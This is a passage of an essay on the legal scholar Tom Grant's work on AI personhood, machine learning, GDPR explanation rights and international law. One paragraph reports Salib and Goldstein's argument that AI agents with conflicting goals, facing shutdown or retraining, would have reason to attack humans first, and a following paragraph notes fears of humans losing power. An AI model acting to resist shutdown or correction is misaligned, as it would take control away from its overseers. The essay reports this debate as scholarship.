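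But the plan also confirms Bryson, Diamantis and Grant's suspicion about motives. Its principal drafter, John Mark Zeberkiewicz, told Spotlight Delaware (2026) that businesses would join the trial for the chance to test an autonomous company with a liability shield. The owner would lose this protection by failing to keep the company adequately funded, but it is unclear how that rule would apply after a large accident. A company that suddenly owes $10 million may no longer meet the bill's definition of adequate funding. If the owner must then make up the difference, the shield offers little protection. If not, the victim can collect only what the company has in its account.

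Any such capital rule is weakened by how easy it is to create many software companies. Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), argues that owners could split a business among many thinly funded AI entities, making a minimum for each one ineffective. The entities might also run on the same underlying model, so one defect could make them all cause harm at once. Delaware's trial is fairly safe from the first problem because a committee must approve every applicant. If the state later let anyone form such a company by filing a document, as it does for ordinary companies, Zucca's objection would fully apply.

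In "AI Rights for Human Safety" (2024), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue for AI rights mainly on grounds of safety rather than compensation. They consider future AI agents whose goals conflict with those of humans. If the law treats these agents as property, people can switch them off or retrain them at any time. The agents then have a reason to attack first, and people who expect an attack have a reason to do the same. Salib and Goldstein propose giving such agents the right to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. Both sides could then gain from repeated trade, and would lose those gains by attacking.

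Grant and his co-authors did not consider this possibility. It bears on Bryson's claim about penalties, because an agent that needs money for its goals has a reason to avoid a fine. The bargain also requires that the agents believe human courts will enforce their rights against humans, and that humans remain strong enough to be worth trading with. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, reject any such bargain. They argue that almost any rights for AI, including those of a company run only by machines, would gradually lead to humans losing power. They want a human in control of every AI system and a register of those systems.

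None of this refutes the 2017 paper's practical advice to be careful. But the paper's last sentence goes further and calls for "ensuring that purely synthetic intelligent entities never become persons, either in law or fact". The premises don't support "never". If personhood is a bundle of separate rights, and each should be granted or refused according to its harms and benefits, the answer could change when the harms do. The authors say that a full treatment would consider the rights one at a time, which they don't attempt. The words "or fact" depend on Bryson's separate view that nobody should build machines with moral claims, which the paper asserts more than it argues for.

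### The two papers of 2017

Grant's two AI papers of 2017 are consistent on their face, since he could describe a loophole in company law and still oppose a new legal status for robots. But the second paper's objections apply fully to the memberless company described in the first. Such a company would have limited funds and, once its founder had withdrawn, no human owner for a court to reach by piercing the corporate veil. If Bayern's reading of American company law is right, anyone could have created the "legal black hole" that Grant and his co-authors feared by filing paperwork in the right American state, even if the European Parliament had rejected electronic persons.

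Anyone who accepts the second paper's argument should therefore want legislatures to close the loophole described in the first, for example by requiring every company to have a member who can be found. Neither paper proposes this. The second does not cite the first or mention Bayern, even where it argues that the legal tools for synthetic personhood already exist. Grant had different co-authors on each paper, so the omission may mean only that he kept the two projects separate. But it left the more immediate of the two risks out of a paper meant as a warning.

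### The law by December 2026

American legislators have mostly sided with Grant and his co-authors, though often for different reasons. Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, traces the first two bans to a backlash against rights for animals and nature. Idaho's 2022 law provides that AI, along with animals, inanimate objects and the environment, "shall not be granted personhood". Its sponsor had warned the legislature about orangutans with rights and a brothel staffed by robots. Utah followed in 2024 with a law that forbids any governmental entity to grant or recognize legal personhood in AI. Liebman points out that North Dakota's legislature, though the state is often listed among those with bans, removed the prohibition from its bill in 2023 and passed only a general definition of "person".

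Several US states have since taken up the subject. In April 2026, Tennessee enacted a law that excludes AI from the meaning of "person" in its code, after a vote of 93 to 2 in the lower house, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy. Oklahoma's House had passed a bill against AI personhood by 94 to 2 the month before. Its sponsor, Cody Maynard, compared AI to a hammer, as SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* reports. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from personhood. In *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, James (2026) reports that a planned bill would also stop people from using AI as a shield against criminal liability, a worry close to that of the 2017 paper.

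Tony Rost, who runs a group concerned with AI consciousness, complains in *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) that these laws close the question permanently, with no date for review. He overstates this, since a legislature can repeal its own statute, and Delaware may legislate the other way in 2027. Utah's ban also faces a court challenge from the Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal-rights group, which argues that it violates the separation of powers. A more practical shortcoming is that a bare ban on personhood, such as Idaho's, does not establish who pays when an AI system does harm.

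The European Union has concentrated on that question. The Commission never proposed electronic persons, and in October 2020 the Parliament itself resolved that AI systems did not need legal personhood. A revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software, including AI, as a product. The manufacturer must compensate people for injury, property damage or loss of personal data caused by a defect, even if the manufacturer was not at fault, and a court may presume the defect when the technology is too complex for the victim to prove it. The directive applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It does not cover purely financial losses, such as those of a supplier whom an AI-run business fails to pay. The Commission has withdrawn a separate proposal on AI liability that would have made fault-based claims under national law easier to prove.

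## The work with Damon Wischik on machine learning, and the return to international law, 2018 to 2026

In his two 2017 papers, Grant did not explain how the software he discussed reaches its decisions. He took up that question with Damon Wischik, a lecturer in computer science at Cambridge and a fellow of the Alan Turing Institute in London. In their book and article, both from 2020, Grant and Wischik argue that lawmakers had misunderstood the technology they were trying to regulate.

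Grant and Wischik (2020) trace *On the path to AI* to Grant's holiday reading in December 2018, when he was rereading Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr. (1841–1935), the American judge and legal thinker. Grant noticed a resemblance between Holmes's view of law and what AI specialists in Cambridge had been telling him about their systems. He tested the idea on Wischik, who had known nothing about Holmes. Grant had reason to be careful, because in a Yale seminar in the early 1990s he had watched the dean lose patience with a student who compared statutes to software at great length.

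### Holmes and machine learning

A conventional computer program follows a procedure that somebody has written. It might put a list of names in order, for example, by sorting each half and then merging the two. If the result is wrong, a programmer can find the mistake by going through the steps. Lawyers called formalists thought of law in much the same way. In their view, a judge applies a rule to the facts and deduces the answer, so a wrong judgment contains an error that a good lawyer could find.

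Holmes rejected this view in "The Path of the Law", a speech of January 1897 from which the book takes its title. He defined law as "the prophecies of what the courts will do in fact". He imagined a bad man who cares nothing for legal principles and only wants to know what the judges are likely to do to him. Machine learning departs from the written procedure in a similar way, because it finds patterns in data and uses them to make predictions about new cases. Grant and Wischik compare law and machine learning in their inputs, their search for patterns, and their predictions.

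Holmes's input was experience, which for him included statutes and past judgments, but also the political theories of the day and the prejudices that judges share with everyone else. The input for machine learning is training data. To build a spam filter, for example, programmers collect many emails that people have already marked as spam or not spam.

Holmes thought that judges find patterns in their experience, often without admitting it. In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the US Supreme Court struck down a limit on bakers' working hours because the limit interfered with freedom of contract. Holmes dissented, and Grant and Wischik read him as suspecting that the real premise was a belief in free markets, which the majority did not state. In machine learning, the pattern is a curve fitted to the data in far more dimensions than anyone could draw. Gradient descent fits the curve by repeatedly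 comparing the system's answers with the known ones and adjusting the system's settings to reduce the error. A trained system has millions of these settings, and Grant and Wischik think that studying them to explain a decision is as futile as studying a judge's brain waves.

The output in both cases is a prediction, which in machine learning does not have to be about the future. A system that labels a photograph "kitten" is predicting a label that a person may already know. Holmes used the word just as broadly when he said that a duty to keep a contract was only a prediction that you would have to pay damages if you broke it.

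An old objection to Holmes is that his definition suits a lawyer advising a client but not a judge on the highest court, who decides cases rather than predicting them. Grant and Wischik reply that even this judge makes predictions, since officials have to carry out the judgment and later courts have to accept it. They add that judgments of the International Court of Justice fit this description especially well, because there is generally nobody to enforce them. But a judge can expect later courts to reject a ruling and still think it correct. In the 1930s the Supreme Court adopted Holmes's view of laws like New York's, but he would hardly have been wrong about the bakers if it had not.

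The book advises lawmakers to ask for "the story behind the training data" instead of the logic behind a decision. Bryson, who endorsed the book, noted that law had been struggling with the social effects of precedent for over a century. The book's advice is good in that prejudice often enters through the data. But two systems trained on the same data can reach different decisions about the same person, so a description of the data doesn't explain why a system refused a particular applicant, any more than a list of every case a judge has read explains a judgment.

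### Where the analogy stops

Grant and Wischik concede that Holmes's "experience" was much wider and messier than any training data. The systems they describe took inputs in a fixed format, such as an image of a set size, and handled unfamiliar situations far worse than people did. They expected the gap to narrow, and it has narrowed faster than the book suggests. Language models now learn from a large share of everything people have written, including court judgments, and can work through legal problems they did not encounter in training.

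They also admit that a legal prediction changes what it predicts. Each judgment becomes part of the law that later judges consider, whereas they write that a translation program does not alter English or French. This contrast has weakened too, because a good deal of the text on the web is now machine-translated and later systems learn from it. But a judge, unlike a translation program, writes with future readers such as the court of appeal in mind.

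Grant and Wischik insist that machine learning "is not thought", and they decline to speculate about whether it might lead to general AI, meaning a machine that matches or exceeds human intelligence. That was a sensible limit for a short book about how existing systems worked, but it meant the book did not address the question that came to dominate public discussion of AI within three years.

### What evidence law suggests about tainted data

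A system that bases its decisions on data will reproduce any prejudice in the data. Grant and Wischik imagine a machine that decides prison sentences. If it were trained on American records, it would continue to give Black defendants a disproportionate share of prison sentences, even though in a narrow sense it would be working reliably.

Grant and Wischik compare such a machine to a jury. Holmes both valued and distrusted juries because they brought the feelings of the community into the courtroom. He also noticed that judges liked to leave awkward questions to juries so that somebody else would take the blame. Grant and Wischik see the same temptation with machines, and they argue that legal personhood for AI would strengthen it by putting more distance between people and the decisions they set in motion.

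Courts have long had to deal with evidence that should not influence a decision, and the book takes three methods from them. The simplest is pruning, in which the judge keeps improper evidence from the jury. Programmers can delete tainted records, but Grant and Wischik argue that deleting enough to change what the system learns would leave too little data. Removing a single sensitive item, such as race, achieves little if the system can infer it from the rest of the record.

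When jurors have already heard something improper, the judge can instead tell them what they may not conclude from it. The book calls this inferential restraint. Programmers can try something similar by limiting what a system can infer. One such method requires the sensitive information, because the system needs data on who belongs to a protected group to guarantee that group equal treatment.

The remaining method, which Grant and Wischik call executional restraint, is to restrict what people do with a conclusion. In *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States* (1920), federal officers had illegally raided a company and then sought a court order for the papers they had found. The officers would still remember what they had read, but Holmes's opinion barred the government from using it. An authority can likewise refuse to act on a machine's output.

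Grant and Wischik call pruning "anathema to computer scientists", which later work has shown to be too strong. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered material relevant to biological weapons out of the training data of language models. The models had little knowledge of it even after the researchers tried to teach it to them, and their other abilities did not noticeably suffer. But weapons biology is a fairly distinct topic, while prejudice, the problem Grant and Wischik had in mind, is spread thinly through millions of ordinary records, so their doubts about pruning it still hold. Executional restraint is also vulnerable, because it depends on a person who can recognize a bad output and is free to reject it. Grant's company-law paper had already warned that human approval might become a formality.

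### A return to logic?

The last chapter is about where computing might go next. Holmes had wondered whether science would one day supply law with firm principles, which would bring it back to something like deduction. Grant and Wischik thought machine learning was more likely to become like law as Holmes found it, with systems that anticipate how other systems will use their outputs. They hoped this might also produce better explanations, because researchers could measure an explanation by how far others could rely on it. Kirchner and colleagues tried something close to this in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), when they trained a model to write solutions to school mathematics problems that a weaker model could check.

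Logic has nonetheless returned as a way to check what learned systems produce. In October 2026 OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Kagan-Kans (2026) reports in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* that five outside experts accepted the proof the following month. It settles only half of a famous prize problem, and the other half, the mass gap, was still open in late November. People can trust such a proof without seeing the training data, but they have no comparable way to check a bank's decision to refuse a loan.

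### "Show Us the Data": a refused borrower goes to court

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. It also protects the personal data of everyone whose records went into the system. Grant and Wischik (2020) argue in *Show Us the Data* that these two rights conflict, and that a lawsuit will expose the conflict.

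Suppose a machine refuses a woman's online loan application, which is one of the GDPR's examples of an automated decision. When she asks why, the lender tells her in general terms what kinds of information its system considers and how its engineers tested it. That answer might satisfy a regulator, or a customer who trusted the lender, but she does not trust the lender and goes to court.

She may have one of several complaints, but she can't yet tell which. Perhaps the lender recorded her income wrongly, in which case her own file may be enough to prove it. Perhaps the system marked her down because she is a woman. Or the system may be lawful but work poorly, like the article's example of a mortgage system that doesn't factor in how much the applicant wants to borrow.

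Suppose the lender now says it refused her because she had changed jobs too often. Her lawyer asks for proof that this was the real reason. Printing out the program wouldn't prove it, because the decision depended on patterns in the records of earlier borrowers. So the lawyer asks for those records, to see how the lender treated men who had changed jobs just as often and whether they repaid. Those records contain the debts and defaults of people who have nothing to do with the case.

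Grant and Wischik expect a company in the lender's position to try five defences:

1. A human being was involved in the decision, so the duty to explain does not apply.
2. The company has given a meaningful explanation of its system.
3. Its explanations follow the regulators' guidelines.
4. It has given a meaningful explanation of the particular decision.
5. Any further explanation would be impossible or disproportionate.

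In general, they answer that the company is now a defendant and cannot judge its own explanations. Good engineering and compliance with guidelines may show that the system was well built, but the borrower is asking about one decision and has no reason to take the lender's word for it. To the defence that a human was involved, they reply that the GDPR requires an explanation "at least" for decisions based solely on automated processing, which leaves courts room to go further. In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice also weakened that defence when it held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily.

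The text of the GDPR gives the fifth defence some support. A company that obtained data from somebody else need not inform the person on its own initiative if doing so would take disproportionate effort. This exception does not apply when the person asks for access, which is when a borrower would most need to overcome the defence.

The lender might also offer the records with the names removed. Grant and Wischik doubt that a claimant who understands machine learning would accept this. The details she needs to look for discrimination may be the ones that identify people, so removing them could hide any discrimination. Grant and Wischik are also sceptical of data rooms, where lawyers inspect files under restrictions, and of private review by a judge, though they accept that both were still untested.

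The weak point in the argument is the claim that proof requires the training data. An independent expert could resubmit the woman's application with only her sex changed, or run thousands of invented applications through the system and compare the results. *On the path to AI* observes that computer scientists look for discrimination by testing systems from the outside. Such tests don't reveal how the system learned to treat women worse, but she may only need to prove that it does. The argument is strongest if her complaint is that the system predicts badly. Outside tests are less useful then, because an expert can't establish that without knowing which real borrowers repaid.

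### What the courts have done

The Court of Justice decided a very similar dispute in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The explanation CK eventually received suggested that CK's credit was good, which did not fit the refusal. A court in Vienna asked whether CK was entitled to enough information to check the explanation, and what should happen if that information included trade secrets or other people's data.

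The Court of Justice held that CK had a right to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to CK's data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different personal details would have changed the result. If a company believes that the information contains trade secrets or protected data about others, it must give that information to the court or the data protection authority, which weighs the competing rights and decides how much the person may see.

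Grant and Wischik had correctly predicted that a demand for an explanation would lead to doubts about its truth, and then to a clash with other people's privacy. Their conclusion that the law could not protect both the right to an explanation and the right to privacy was too absolute. The Court treated them as interests to be balanced case by case, and its solution is a form of the private review that they had distrusted. It is not yet clear how well this will work. A judge or a small regulator may struggle to tell from a huge body of data whether an explanation is true, and a claimant who cannot see the evidence has to trust somebody else's reading of it.

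The article's main example is a group of Uber drivers who wanted to know how the company's software profiled them and assigned work. In April 2023, in litigation backed by the same campaign group, Worker Info Exchange, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered Uber to disclose the main factors behind certain automated decisions and the weight it gave them. Neither court required a company to give a claimant the records of all the people its system had learned from.

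### Back to states and treaties

Grant was on leave from Cambridge by the time both works appeared. From 2019 to 2021 he worked at the US State Department as senior adviser for strategic planning in the bureau that deals with the spread of nuclear and other weapons. In 2021 the United States named him to the roster of the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague, a list of lawyers from which states can choose arbitrators.

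Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 brought Grant back to the subject of his 2015 book. He became lead counsel to a study group at the New Lines Institute, a Washington think tank, and the lead author of its plan for reparations. The plan called on governments to act together so that Russian state assets frozen abroad could pay for the damage. It went well beyond the earlier book, which had largely stopped at the duty of non-recognition. In 2023 he gave evidence on the war to the Helsinki Commission, a US government body that monitors security and human rights in Europe.

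His *Nuclear Arms Control in Peril* (2024) defends the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. Apart from supervising master's students, he has done little work on AI in this period. Wolfson College's *Tom Grant* still lists AI and the law among his research interests, but the latest work on AI it includes is the 2020 book with Wischik. The closest work since then is a 2023 chapter, with F. Scott Kieff, on patents and security in 5G networks and connected devices.

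Grant is also editing parts of the tenth edition of *Oppenheim's International Law*, a standard treatise that first appeared in 1905. His sections cover state succession, neutrality, decolonization, trade and customs unions, and the recognition of states and governments, the subject of his first book.
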